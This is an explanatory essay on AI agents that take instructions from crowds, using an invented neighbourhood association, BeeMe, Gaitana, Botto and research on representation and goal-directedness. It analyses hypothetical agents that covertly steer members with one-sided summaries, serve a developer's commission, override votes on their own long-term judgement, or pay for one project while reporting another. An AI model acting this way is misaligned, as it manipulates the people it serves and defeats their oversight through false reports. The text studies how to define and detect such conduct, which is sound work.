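# Distinguishing responsiveness to crowd instructions from covert control by AI agents

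## An AI agent that takes instructions from a crowd

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to software tools, that takes actions such as sending messages, operating a computer, or spending money. Most agents work for one person or firm. A crowd-instructed agent works for a group, and its designers intend the combined input of many people to determine what it does. Those people may be viewers of a live stream, members of an online community, or citizens who send proposals to a political party.

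It is fairly clear what it means for an agent to obey a single user, but less clear what it means to obey a crowd. A crowd has no instruction to give until somebody has asked it a question, collected the answers and combined them, and the agent often does much of that work. An agent that helps form the instructions can decide the outcome even while following them exactly, and comparing its actions with the instructions would reveal nothing wrong.

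In an invented example, an association has 90 members in three blocs of 30. Its common fund could pay for three projects: a garden, lighting along the paths, and a playground. An AI agent gathers the members' views, puts questions to them and spends the money. No bloc has a majority alone, but any two together have 60 of the 90 votes.

### The instruction loop

The agent's work goes round in a loop of six steps.

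1. *The members' inputs.* Members vote, answer questions or write to the agent. The agent can influence them through the questions it asks, the options it lists and the facts it supplies alongside.
2. *The aggregation rule.* A procedure such as a majority vote turns 90 inputs into one instruction. With ballots, and a rule that somebody else chose, the agent has little room here. With free text it has a lot. "Lamps would be nice if there's money left after the garden" has to go on some pile, and the agent picks the pile.
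3. *The agent's reading of the result.* An instruction to pay for lighting leaves open how many lamps, on which paths, and what to do if the quote comes in a fifth over budget. These leftover choices are the agent's discretion.
4. *The action.* The agent pays. It could also delay, pay for half, or pay for something else.
5. *What the crowd then sees.* Members learn what happened largely from the agent's own report, so the agent has influence over what they believe it did and how well it went.
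6. *The next inputs.* Members who have read that the lamps were a success may ask for more lamps. The agent adds nothing new at this step, but whatever it did at the earlier ones arrives here.

The first step, in which the agent finds out what people want, probably deserves the most suspicion. Low and Duys, who built the public platform Habermolt, describe it in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026). Each participant has a personal agent that interviews them, writes what it learns into a memory, and joins debates on their behalf. The agents then propose and rank statements that the whole group might accept. Low and Duys concede that the interview is a sensitive step because the agent decides what to ask, what to record and how to read a vague answer, which gives it a lot of influence. In their example, a debate on banning social media for under-15s, a parent leans towards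 a ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An agent could report either answer accurately and still have influenced it by choosing the question.

Low and Duys's remedy is to let users come back and correct the record. They also tried an email that flagged the position a user was most likely to dispute, but the system itself predicted which position that was. They found that getting users to return was at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

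A little notation helps to separate obedience from influence. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and write an AI system as a function

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) = Y.$$

The system takes an input $X$ and the stated preferences $P_1$ to $P_n$ of its $n$ stakeholders, and returns an outcome $Y$. For the association, $n$ is 90, $X$ is the balance of the fund plus the contractors' quotes, and $Y$ is a payment. Bachmann and colleagues allow preferences to change over time but leave open what changes them. Suppose, then, that $S^t$ stands for everything the agent shows the members in round $t$: its questions, summaries and reports. Each member's next input depends partly on that:

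$$P_i^{t+1} = g_i(P_i^t, S^t).$$

Obedience is a property of $f$. Steering here means any influence the agent has on what the crowd instructs, whether open or hidden, welcome or not. This influence runs through $S^t$, so an agent can have a faultless $f$ in every round and still choose each $S^t$ to bring about a particular $Y$.

Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system may use people's stated preferences as information for advancing its own core objective, against those people's interests. They also leave the company that controls the system off the list of stakeholders, because the company decides what $f$ is. So if an agent steers, it may be pursuing the company's aim.

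### A controlled object with no aims

Twitch Plays Pokémon is the clearest real example of the loop. In February 2014, an anonymous Australian programmer opened a channel on the streaming site Twitch. A script read the viewers' chat for the names of Game Boy buttons and pressed those buttons in the video game *Pokémon Red*. About 1.16 million people took part, as many as 121,000 at once, and they finished the game after 16 days.

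At first the script executed commands one after another, a mode that became known as "anarchy". The game's hero walked in circles and got stuck in corners. Six days in, with the players stuck on a maze-like puzzle, the programmer added "democracy", in which the script tallied commands over about 30 seconds and executed the most common one. Many players hated this and flooded the chat with "start9", a command that opened and closed the pause menu nine times. The programmer then let the players vote on the mode itself, requiring a supermajority to switch to democracy but only a majority to switch back.

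Neither the hero nor the script had any aims. The players' commands changed the game, and what they saw on screen shaped what they typed next, but the script only relayed the picture the game produced and could not choose a different one. The outside influence here came from the programmer, who picked the game, limited the use of the start button, added the second mode and set the thresholds. He did this openly, and the players fought him over it.

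### AI agents with a public

An agent run by a language model, unlike one run by a script, has to decide what to do about the messages it reads. In the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, several AI models, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal in a group chat. Between April and August 2025, any viewer could write in that chat, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Some viewers helped stuck agents, others sent them on random errands, and a few trolled them.

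The Village had no rule for combining these messages into one instruction, so the agents had discretion over nearly everything, which makes it a loose example of a crowd-instructed agent. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* shows that they used this discretion unevenly. After deciding to write a story, they followed a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people around it, and 23 people came to a San Francisco park in June 2025 and voted on how the story should branch. But when one agent made up a mailing list of 93 contacts, the agents spent four days looking for it, even though several viewers repeatedly told them it had never existed. Nothing suggests that the agent had a purpose in making up the list. Once newer models could manage without help, the organisers closed the chat, and they now set the goals themselves.

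Botto is an AI artist that a team of artists and technologists created in 2021. Every week, Fortune (2023) reported, its algorithms generate 4,000 to 8,000 images, and a "taste model" selects 350 of them for the community to vote on. The winning image goes to auction, and the votes train both the taste model and the prompt generator. This weekly cycle continued through 2025. On Fortune's figures, the taste model discards between 91 and 96 percent of the images before anyone votes. The project's own site, Botto, gives tens of thousands of prompts and images a week, which would make the discarded share even larger. Voters choose the winner and, over time, influence which images they are offered, but they never see the discarded images, so their votes can't show a preference for them. The votes are also hard to interpret because, as the artist Mario Klingemann acknowledged to Fortune (2025),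 voters may be torn between the picture they like and the picture they expect to sell.

In politics, people have mostly kept the later steps of the loop for themselves. Team Mirai, a young Japanese party that won eleven seats in the House of Representatives in February 2026, uses an AI Interviewer that explains an issue to voters, answers their questions and challenges their thinking. According to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), the party also collected more than 38,000 questions and more than 6,000 policy suggestions for its manifesto through its AI Policy app. A campaign engineer recalls in *QA with Leon Erichsen* that the team built a way for AI to process over 2,000 proposed amendments. The party still makes the decisions, and after reviewing dozens of public suggestions on the sales tax, it kept its unpopular position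 that the tax should stay the same. The crowd therefore advises Team Mirai rather than instructing it, and any steering by the interviewer or the app would affect policy only through the party's own judgement. The Schneier on Security article is admiring and draws on an interview with the party's founder, and it does not report how many voters changed their opinion during a session.

The closest real example to the association is Gaitana, from northern Colombia. According to El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026), it started as a platform where young people of the indigenous Zenú community voted on how to spend local budgets, with AI summarising the proposals and organising the consensus. Its creator, Carlos Redondo, then took it into the legislative elections of March 2026. The law does not allow a non-human candidate, so he and a colleague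 stood in its place and promised to vote in Congress as the platform's users decided. Under the plan described in Ynet's *AI enters politics*, Gaitana would turn a 200-page bill into five infographics and send them to a community of more than 10,000 people. It would then reduce their replies to "yes" or "no" and count them, and whichever side passed 50 percent would determine the vote in Congress. The process was never used there because Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes and no seat, as Acosta (2026) reports in *‘Gaitana IA’*.

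The founders did consider abuse. In LiFO's *Ψηφίζοντας αλγόριθμο στην Κολομβία* (2026), Redondo said that sabotage would take about 6,000 people. His co-founder Natalia Aase told Acosta that one might manipulate an individual, but not a hundred people whose identities one does not know. Both answers assume that an attacker would have to win people over one at a time, and neither addresses the infographics. Five pictures that leave out what a bill costs would reach all 10,000 members at once, and whoever makes them need not know any names. Aase also stresses that Gaitana is not like ChatGPT and only organises what its users provide. That may be so, but condensing 200 pages into five pictures requires choosing what to leave out. None of this suggests that anyone meant to mislead the community, but the plan left the most influential step to the software and put its safeguards on the count.

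### Four situations

Suppose the association holds a simple ballot, in which each member has one vote and the option with the most votes wins. The path gets its lamps, but the members could have arrived at that result in four quite different ways.

| Situation | Votes had the agent added nothing | Votes actually cast | Agent pays for | Agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows without steering | Lighting 60, garden 30 | Lighting 60, garden 30 | Lighting | Lighting |
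| Follows after steering | Garden 60, lighting 30 | Lighting 60, garden 30 | Lighting | Lighting |
| Departs openly | Garden 60, lighting 30 | Garden 60, lighting 30 | Lighting | Lighting, against the vote |
| Departs while pretending to follow | Garden 60, lighting 30 | Garden 60, lighting 30 | Lighting | Garden |

Someone who has the ballots and the bank statement can detect both kinds of departure from the crowd's instructions. The agent that departs openly has also announced it, perhaps with a good reason, and the members can overrule it or switch it off. These records can't distinguish the two obedient agents, which differ only in the first column, because no one records the votes that people would otherwise have cast.

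The first column may not always have a definite entry. Someone has to fill it in by asking the members a question, and the parent in the Habermolt example gave opposite answers to two reasonable questions, so it is unclear which one was the answer before steering.

### A provisional definition

Following after steering is often harmless. An agent that tells the members that the lamps would cost twice what they think has steered them, and they would presumably thank it. The worrying cases need a narrower term. Provisionally, *covert control* is steering that decides the outcome, serves an aim the crowd did not give the agent, and works in a way the crowd does not know about. Each of these conditions will have to be tested against harder cases, but the example of the association already partly illustrates what they mean.

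An agent's steering counts as control only if it decides the outcome. The members lean towards the garden over lighting by 60 to 30, and the agent sends them a summary that dwells on falls after dark. If ten members switch to lighting, the garden still wins by 50 to 40, and the agent has steered without controlling the decision. If sixteen switch, lighting wins by 46 to 44.

The condition about aims depends on what the members asked for. If they had told the agent last year to reduce accidents on the paths, the summary serves their aim, however one-sided it is. If the agent's developer earns a commission on lamps, and training has rewarded the agent for selling them, the summary serves an aim that no member gave the agent. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything. It also does not settle whether the summary is manipulation, which philosophers define in competing ways.

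Botto's taste model has a large influence on which image wins. The project discloses that the model cuts the week's work to 350 images, so voters can know about the cut but not which images it removed. This is a difficulty for the definition, because it is unclear how much a crowd must know before the influence stops being covert.

The agent that pays for lamps but reports a garden falls outside the definition because, although it acts covertly and gets its way, it has not influenced what the members instructed. It has ignored their instructions and lied about it, and anyone who visited the empty plot would find out. If nobody does so before the next round, members who believe they already have a garden will vote for something else, and the false report will then be influencing their instructions too.

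## What it means to respond to a crowd

An agent can do what most of its crowd asked for while ignoring the crowd. Suppose a developer has set the association's agent to spend any balance on lighting. If 60 of the 90 members vote for lighting, the payment matches the majority's wishes, but the agent would have made the same payment even if all 90 had voted for a garden.

Suppose instead that the agent pays for lighting only if at least 75 members vote for it, and otherwise leaves the money in the bank. With 60 votes in favour, it refuses, against the wishes of two thirds of the members. But 15 more votes would have changed its decision, so it is still responding to the members.

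*Agreement* means that the action matches what most people asked for. *Responsiveness* means that the action depends on the crowd's input and would have been different if the input had been suitably different. The agent that always buys lamps can agree with the crowd without being responsive, while the agent with the 75-vote bar can be responsive without doing what most people asked for. The word "suitably" excludes agents that depend on the wrong features of the input, such as one that buys lamps whenever the messages contain enough exclamation marks.

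Political scientists have run into the same distinction with legislators. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, uses "congruence" for agreement and measures responsiveness as the slope $\beta$ in a regression,

$$Y_n = \alpha + \beta Y_n^* + e_n,$$

where $Y_n$ is what legislator $n$ did, $Y_n^*$ is what the constituents wanted and $e_n$ is an error term. (A slope is only a correlation, so it is weaker than a claim about what the legislator would have done otherwise, but it is what voting records allow.) In his example the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10. Then they change their minds and want $11. A government that responds perfectly adds the same dollar, and the wage of $12 is as far from their wishes as before. A government that does nothing now agrees with them exactly.

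To find out whether this matters in practice, Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by American state legislators with their constituents' votes on the same 33 laws, which citizens later challenged in referendums. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. The slope, which measures responsiveness, was 1.08, meaning that each extra percentage point of support in a district went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. But when he calculated agreement and responsiveness separately for each law and chamber, he found no relation between them, and the more responsive group of legislators was sometimes the one that agreed less with its voters. Laws that provoke a referendum are more contentious than most, so the pattern may differ for routine business.

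Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, had already found something similar for whole states. Across 39 policies, state policy was highly responsive to public opinion but matched the majority only half the time. Both can be true if, for example, the threshold is set too high, like the 75 votes in the association.

### One set of messages, three commands

Agreement and responsiveness both presuppose that the crowd's input amounts to a single instruction, but it often amounts to several. Suppose all 90 members write to the agent over a week, and this time they don't keep to their blocs. Each member names a project and rates how much it matters to them from 0 to 10.

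| Project | Members | Average importance | Total importance | When they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 46 | 2 | 92 | Monday to Thursday |
| Playground | 20 | 9 | 180 | Monday to Thursday |
| Lighting | 24 | 3 | 72 | Friday, after a fall on the path |

If the agent goes by majority, the garden wins. If it goes by intensity, the playground wins easily. If it goes by the latest messages, because Friday's accident may have changed people's minds, it buys lamps. Majority rule gives everyone an equal say but treats a mild preference like a desperate need. Adding up intensity corrects that, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate by writing "10". Going by the latest messages takes new information into account, but it gives more weight to whoever happens to be online.

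So the agent has discretion even if it is perfectly loyal and has no aims of its own. Whichever project it picks, at least 44 members can name a reasonable rule under which it should have picked something else. The dispute over "anarchy" and "democracy" in Twitch Plays Pokémon was a simple case of this problem.

A group can reduce this discretion by choosing the rule before anyone knows which project it favours. Some discretion will remain, such as deciding whether a member who asks for a garden on Tuesday and lamps on Friday has changed her mind or wants both.

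### An AI system as a social choice function

Bachmann and colleagues propose to treat this as a problem that social choice theory has already studied. Once the input $X$ is fixed, their function $f$ becomes a social choice function, which is a rule that takes voters' preferences over some candidates and selects one. The stakeholders are the voters and the possible outputs are the candidates. The standard tests for voting rules then apply to the AI system as well:

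- *Anonymity:* the system gives every stakeholder's preferences the same weight.
- *Participation:* nobody gets a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent.
- *Unanimity:* if everyone prefers one available outcome to another, the system does not choose the other. The *majority criterion* asks the same when only a majority prefers it.
- *Pareto efficiency:* the system does not choose an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

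The agent that always buys lamps passes anonymity because it ignores everyone equally, a loophole that Bachmann and colleagues point out. It also passes participation, because no vote can make the outcome worse. It fails only when all the members prefer something else, which violates unanimity. The majority criterion can rule out every option, because majorities can form a cycle in which each option loses to another.

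Because most AI systems are partly random, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system violates each test rather than demanding that it never does. They also suggest comparing the outcome with the one the system produces when it ignores its stakeholders. If people prefer the outcome produced by ignoring them, asking them has made matters worse. A partly random system may also give different outputs on two occasions without responding to anyone's input, so one change of action following one change of input is weak evidence that it responded.

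Fairness over time is another complication. If the association votes by majority every year, two blocs can win every time and the remaining 30 members never get anything. Proportionality would let a group with a third of the members influence at least a third of the decisions. That may well be fairer, but it sometimes means overruling that year's majority, and somebody has to decide that the members want this from their agent.

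The proposal is conceptual, and Bachmann and colleagues report no trial of it. They leave open who the stakeholders are, how much weight each should have, how to build benchmarks for violations, and how to elicit preferences from people who are not experts. The association can identify its stakeholders from its membership list, but a live stream has only whoever is watching. How preferences are elicited matters most for steering, because $f$ starts from stated preferences, and the agent may have finished its interviews before $f$ is applied.

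### BeeMe

*BeeMe* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2020) describes in detail an event in which a human, rather than an AI agent, turned a crowd's messages into commands. The MIT Media Lab's project page for the event announced that on Halloween night in 2018, an actor would give up their free will and let Internet users control their every action. The users had to help the actor defeat an evil AI called Zookd.

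The platform split the users at random into two crowds, without telling them, and each crowd directed one actor around the MIT campus. Users watched live video from their actor and typed suggestions. A human operator in a control room read the suggestions, chose a command and spoke it into the actor's earpiece. The researchers gave the operators clear instructions to relay only commands that the crowd agreed on. The operators also sent messages to the crowds to give them missions and advance the story.

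The platform had a voting system that would have left the operators little to interpret, but it was hardly used. According to Pescetelli and colleagues, users moved to the chat because it was faster. But MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports in *A collaborative quest* that some users could not submit or vote on choices, and that the team switched to chat in response. Either way, the operators had to read free text quickly. There were 1,935 logins, and 683 people sent 6,102 chat messages. In about an hour, the two actors carried out 91 and 84 actions, or one command to each actor roughly every 40 seconds, with about 35 messages per command.

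Both crowds completed all ten missions, and when the game finally let each character betray the other, both crowds chose to cooperate. But the command that reached the actor was among the crowd's most frequent suggestions in only 36 percent of cases for one crowd and 22 percent for the other. Often the operator picked something that only one user, or nobody, had mentioned.

While the actor was making tea, one user complained, "Nobody said to make tea." Another objected that the tea was a very old command, and others thought it was all scripted. Users were much more patient when the operator had picked up a real suggestion from the chat, even one with little support.

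Timing probably explains some of the mismatch. Roughly the first 40 percent of the messages between two commands often referred to the earlier command. When two suggestions were about equally popular, an operator sometimes relayed one, waited for the actor to finish, and then relayed the other, though the chat had moved on. The second command looks unsupported if one counts only the messages since the last action, so the figures of 36 and 22 percent may make the operators look somewhat less responsive than they were.

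#### The matching algorithms

Pescetelli and colleagues then asked whether simple algorithms could do the operators' job. They split the chat into segments between consecutive commands and reduced every message and command to a verb and a noun. They developed six matching rules on one crowd's data and tested them on the other's. Each rule's score is the proportion of the operator's commands it matched, except that the bag-of-words rule gives partial credit. Chance performance was about 2 percent.

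| Rule | What it compares with the operator's command | All commands | Arbitrary ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | The most frequent verb-noun pair | 5.5% | 21% |
| Loose match | Any of the five most frequent pairs | 8% | 31% |
| Bag of words | The share of the command's words that the rule finds, in any order | 22% | 61% |
| Moment match | At least half the words, among five pairs ranked with a weight for recency | 31% | 84% |
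| Decay match | The same, with a different recency formula | 30% | 84% |

The sixth rule, the indicator match, works like the last two but ranks the pairs by frequency alone.

It would be premature to conclude from the jump to 84 percent that machines are fair and humans are biased. Pescetelli and colleagues called a command arbitrary if it had appeared in the chat only once or not at all. Removing those commands excludes the cases where the operator disregarded the crowd. If the full match rises from 5.5 to 21 percent, at most about a quarter of the commands, some two dozen, were left. The test is also lenient, because a command usually has two words and only one has to match, so "make tea" can count as a match for "make noise".

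Pescetelli and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty: the rules are scored on how closely they match the operators' choices. An algorithm with a perfect score on all the commands would have ignored the crowd just as often as the operators did. The scores show that frequency and recency together predict the operators' choices fairly well when the operators were listening to the crowd. They don't show whether an algorithm would have served the crowd better. Pescetelli and colleagues say that would require other measures, such as user satisfaction, and they call their results a proof of concept.

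They also built a version that runs live and gives each suggestion $b$ the score

$$S_b = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d_i + \beta}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of messages making the suggestion, $d_i$ is the age of each message, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A message of age $3\beta$ counts half as much as a new one, so six new messages outweigh ten of that age, although a plain count would favour the ten. The programmer who sets $\beta$ decides how quickly messages lose influence, and so takes over discretion that the operator used to have.

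#### Overload or swaying

Pescetelli and colleagues offer two explanations for why the operators departed from their instructions so often. The operators may have been overloaded, which is plausible at 35 messages per command. Or they may have been steering events in a direction they preferred, for instance to keep the story going or to help an actor who was stuck. Either would produce commands with little support in the chat, and the log can't be used to tell them apart because it doesn't record what an operator had read or why they chose a command. An operator who acted deliberately was departing from the crowd while pretending to follow it. Because the users could all read the same chat, they could at least see the gap between it and the commands, which isn't possible when members write to an agent privately.

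### Delegates and trustees

An operator who ignored the chat to rescue a stuck actor could say that the crowd wanted above all to win. Politicians have long defended themselves this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes a *delegate*, who follows constituents' expressed preferences, from a *trustee*, who follows their own understanding of the best course. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them.

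In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin took representing to mean making people present again, which she thought creates a tension. Representatives need room to act on their own view of people's interests, and the people need to be able to judge them by what the people themselves prefer. She advised against trying to resolve this tension. In her view, representatives may disobey the people but should be judged by the reasons they give for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that her account relies on people's objective interests without adequately explaining how to identify them.

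Pitkin also distinguished four meanings of representation, and an agent could represent people in some of these senses without the others. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position and how others hold them to account, so the association's agent has it if the members appointed it and can switch it off. Descriptive representation is resemblance, as when developers train an agent on the members' own views. Symbolic representation depends on whether the members accept the agent as standing for them. Substantive representation is what the agent does on their behalf, and an agent that represents them in the other three senses may still spend their money badly.

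In *Representation Rethought* (2009), the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued that "delegate" and "trustee" each combine three separate questions. The first is whether representatives aim at the good of the whole or of some part of it. The second is whether they rely on their own judgement of what serves that aim or on somebody else's. The third is how far they are moved by the prospect of reward or punishment, such as losing an election. Rehfeld calls this last one responsiveness, but he means responsiveness to sanctions, and an agent can follow every ballot without being moved by sanctions at all. The three can combine in eight ways. An agent might aim at the good of all 90 members, rely on its own estimate of what lamps cost, and be indifferent to being switched off. Calling it a trustee would hide the fact that it took its aims from the members and supplied only the judgement itself.

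That separation is harder to maintain when the agent judges what is good for people. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how each outcome would affect that person in the short and the long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. On contested issues, putting the weight on the long term moved the votes towards the model's default, which is how it votes when it represents nobody. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57 percent of the time as a delegate and 72 percent as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the shares were 63 and 83 percent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

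In the trustee's favour, Fulay and colleagues also found that trustee votes came closer to the experts on topics where experts largely agree, such as carbon emissions and vaccines. But each model's default already agreed with the experts on all of these topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustee was deferring to expertise or just following its own default. The voters were simulated and the models are now old, and newer ones may have different defaults. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious when an agent says it overruled people for their own long-term good.

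### When departing is still faithful

Suppose the members vote for lighting based on a quote for 4,000, and the contractor then asks for 8,000. An agent that pays anyway has followed the instruction literally, but it would probably serve the members better by holding the payment, telling them the new price, and asking again. They can check the price with a phone call, and the decision stays with them.

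Suppose the price is unchanged, but the agent buys a garden instead of the lamps that 60 people voted for, because it believes the members underrate how much a garden would benefit them in ten years. The agent may be right, but the members cannot check this, so they would have to trust it on the kind of question where Fulay and colleagues found models drifting towards their own defaults. I would not call this faithful service merely because the agent meant well, and presumably the people who voted for lamps would not either.

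In cases between these, the reason for a departure matters more than its size. A departure is easiest to defend if it serves an aim that the members gave the agent, rests on something they can verify, and can be reversed by them. The agent also has to announce it, since members can't apply Pitkin's test without hearing the reasons. There isn't always time to ask the members again. A BeeMe operator had 40 seconds, and an icy path may need attention before another ballot can be held. Members can settle some of these decisions beforehand, for example by telling the agent to take the cheaper lamps if a quote is too high.

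Some refusals are meant to protect other people, not to serve the crowd. For example, a few BeeMe users told the actors to undress. An operator who declines to pass that on is protecting the actor, and even a unanimous crowd does not change what the operator owes the actor. An agent in that position should say that it is refusing and not pretend that the crowd asked for something different.

### When a few members do most of the talking

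BeeMe also attracted users whom Pescetelli and colleagues call saboteurs, who made irrelevant demands and tried to force them through by repeating them or typing them in capitals. The Tech reported that some of the email addresses were fake, which led the team to suspect an attack by malicious accounts.

The live scoring formula would have helped such people. Its $M$ counts messages regardless of who sent them, so a user who repeats a command ten times adds ten terms to the sum. In the association, eight members who send twelve messages each produce 96, while the other 82 members, who send one each, produce 82. An agent that counts messages will do what the eight want and can present an accurate tally as proof that it listened to the group.

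Counting each member once fixes this, as long as the agent knows who the members are. Where anyone can open an account, the eight can open more and be counted as eighty. Low turnout lets a minority decide the outcome even if nobody cheats. Gaitana's founder thought sabotage would take about 6,000 people, but if questions were decided by a majority of replies and only 1,000 users had replied to one, 501 would have been enough.

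A loud minority may also have a legitimate request, though. The eight may be the parents of children who use wheelchairs, asking for a path their children can use, and the silent 82 may not mind either way. The agent cannot distinguish this from capture by counting messages. If it quietly discounts the eight in the name of fairness, it gains considerable power by deciding for itself whose wishes are real. It does better to tell everyone how many people wrote and how concentrated the messages were, and to ask the silent members directly. For a decision that is hard to undo, it might also wait for a minimum turnout that the members have agreed on.

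### A perfect score

Suppose an association has a list of 90 members, one vote each, and a majority rule that the members chose themselves. An examiner tests the agent on a choice between paying for a garden and paying for lighting, trying all 91 possible totals, from 0 votes for lighting to 90. The agent pays for the winner each time and asks for another vote on a 45–45 tie, so it is as responsive to the votes as any agent could be.

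Before the real vote, the agent sends members its summary about falls after dark. As in the earlier example, just enough of them switch from the garden to lighting for lighting to win, and the agent pays for lighting, as it should. Its perfect test score is still accurate, because the examiner supplied the ballots and the summary played no part in the test. Replaying the decision with different ballots would expose the agent that always buys lamps, but this one would pass.

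Agreement is no better as a safeguard. An agent that prefers to buy lamps can raise its agreement score by persuading the members to want lamps, so its actions may closely match their wishes because it helped shape those wishes. Matsusaka considered a similar problem, since a legislator's vote might have influenced the later referendum. He thought this unlikely because few citizens know how their representative voted on such bills. Influence is harder to rule out for a crowd-instructed agent, which reports to its crowd after every round.

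Even if the BeeMe operators had relayed the most popular suggestion every time, the crowd would still have been choosing commands for missions that the operators had sent it.

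## When an agent's goals are its own

Steering amounts to covert control only if it serves an aim that the crowd did not give the agent. In the association, the agent's summary about falls after dark turned a 60–30 lead for the garden into a 46–44 win for lighting. The agent may have wanted lighting, the developer may have wanted the commission on the lamps, or the agent may have picked up the worried tone of many council newsletters without anyone intending the result. Each case calls for a different remedy, so the members need some way to find out whether the summary served an aim and, if so, whose.

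### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. It lets us talk about a machine's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. On this view, the members can say that the agent wants lamps if assuming so helps them predict its next summary.

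But "it always writes about falls" may predict the next summary as well as an explanation based on a goal. A habit and a goal can produce the same behaviour while circumstances stay the same. Telling them apart requires changing what the behaviour leads to.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build a definition on this idea in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

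In their worked example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so heading right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, heading right succeeds 30 percent of the time. A mouse that has had a chance to learn about the move will now head left, which is evidence that it was after the cheese and did not just like going right.

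The members could try the same thing. Suppose the lamp seller stops paying the developer a commission and a plant nursery starts paying one. If the agent learns of this and starts writing warmly about gardens, it was probably seeking the commission. If it keeps writing about falls, it wasn't seeking the commission, at least not directly.

The words "at least" are needed because an aim can belong to the process that made the agent. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and makes the room even colder, so it fails their test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems that developers train by reward and then freeze. The frozen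 system won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but training it with those changed effects would have produced a different system.

In the association's case, an agent may mention falls purely out of habit, and that habit may exist only because earlier versions that mentioned falls sold more lamps. In this sense, the aim belongs to the training process rather than the agent. The same idea helps clarify the word "serves" in the definition of covert control. Steering *serves* an aim if somebody or something in the chain that produced it (the agent, its training process, its operator or a group of members) would have produced different steering had the results been different. Otherwise, the steering benefits the lamp seller only by luck.

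### Putting a number on it

Goal-directedness probably comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure it by asking how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In a slightly simplified notation, their score for a single decision is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right].$$

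Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $D$ its decision, $k$ the number of options and $U$ the goal. Each $\pi'$ models a system that pursues $U$ with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum selects the model that best predicts $\pi$, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

In their example, another mouse finds cheese on the left or the right with equal probability and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose choices can't affect the goal.

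Reaching an easy goal gives less evidence about an agent than reaching a hard one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, an optimal system's score for that target fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. Similarly, if nearly any summary would have led the association to choose lamps, its choice reveals little about the agent.

The score also depends heavily on which goals and results one thinks to measure. An agent may score close to zero if nobody has considered its aim. Conversely, every system that behaves predictably is perfectly "directed" at its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very insightful. The members should look at votes and payments instead.

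Even then, the score doesn't distinguish goals from habits. An agent that has written about falls every month, while lamps paid a commission every month, gets the full 0.69 for the goal of selling lamps, whether it is pursuing the commission or repeating itself. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that changing the circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work. Their method already requires running different behaviours in the agent's environment, which the members of an association normally can't do.

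### Incentive

Examining an agent's situation is often easier than examining the agent itself. An *incentive* is a feature of the agent's objective that makes influencing people useful for achieving it, and one can look for it before the agent acts. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this with *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, a square marks the agent's decision, a diamond marks what the agent's designers have set it to maximise, and circles mark everything else.

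Suppose the association's agent has proposed to pay for lighting, and its developer trains it to maximise the number of members who approve. The diagram has nodes for the agent's post, the crowd's opinion and the approval. Arrows run from the post to opinion and from opinion to approval. A third arrow runs directly from the post to approval, because members also react to how a post is written. The agent can write a neutral post or one about falls. Members approve if they favour lighting, but five would find the post about falls alarmist and withhold their approval.

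| Post | Members who favour lighting afterwards | Approvals lost over the tone | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| About falls | 46 | 5 | 41 |

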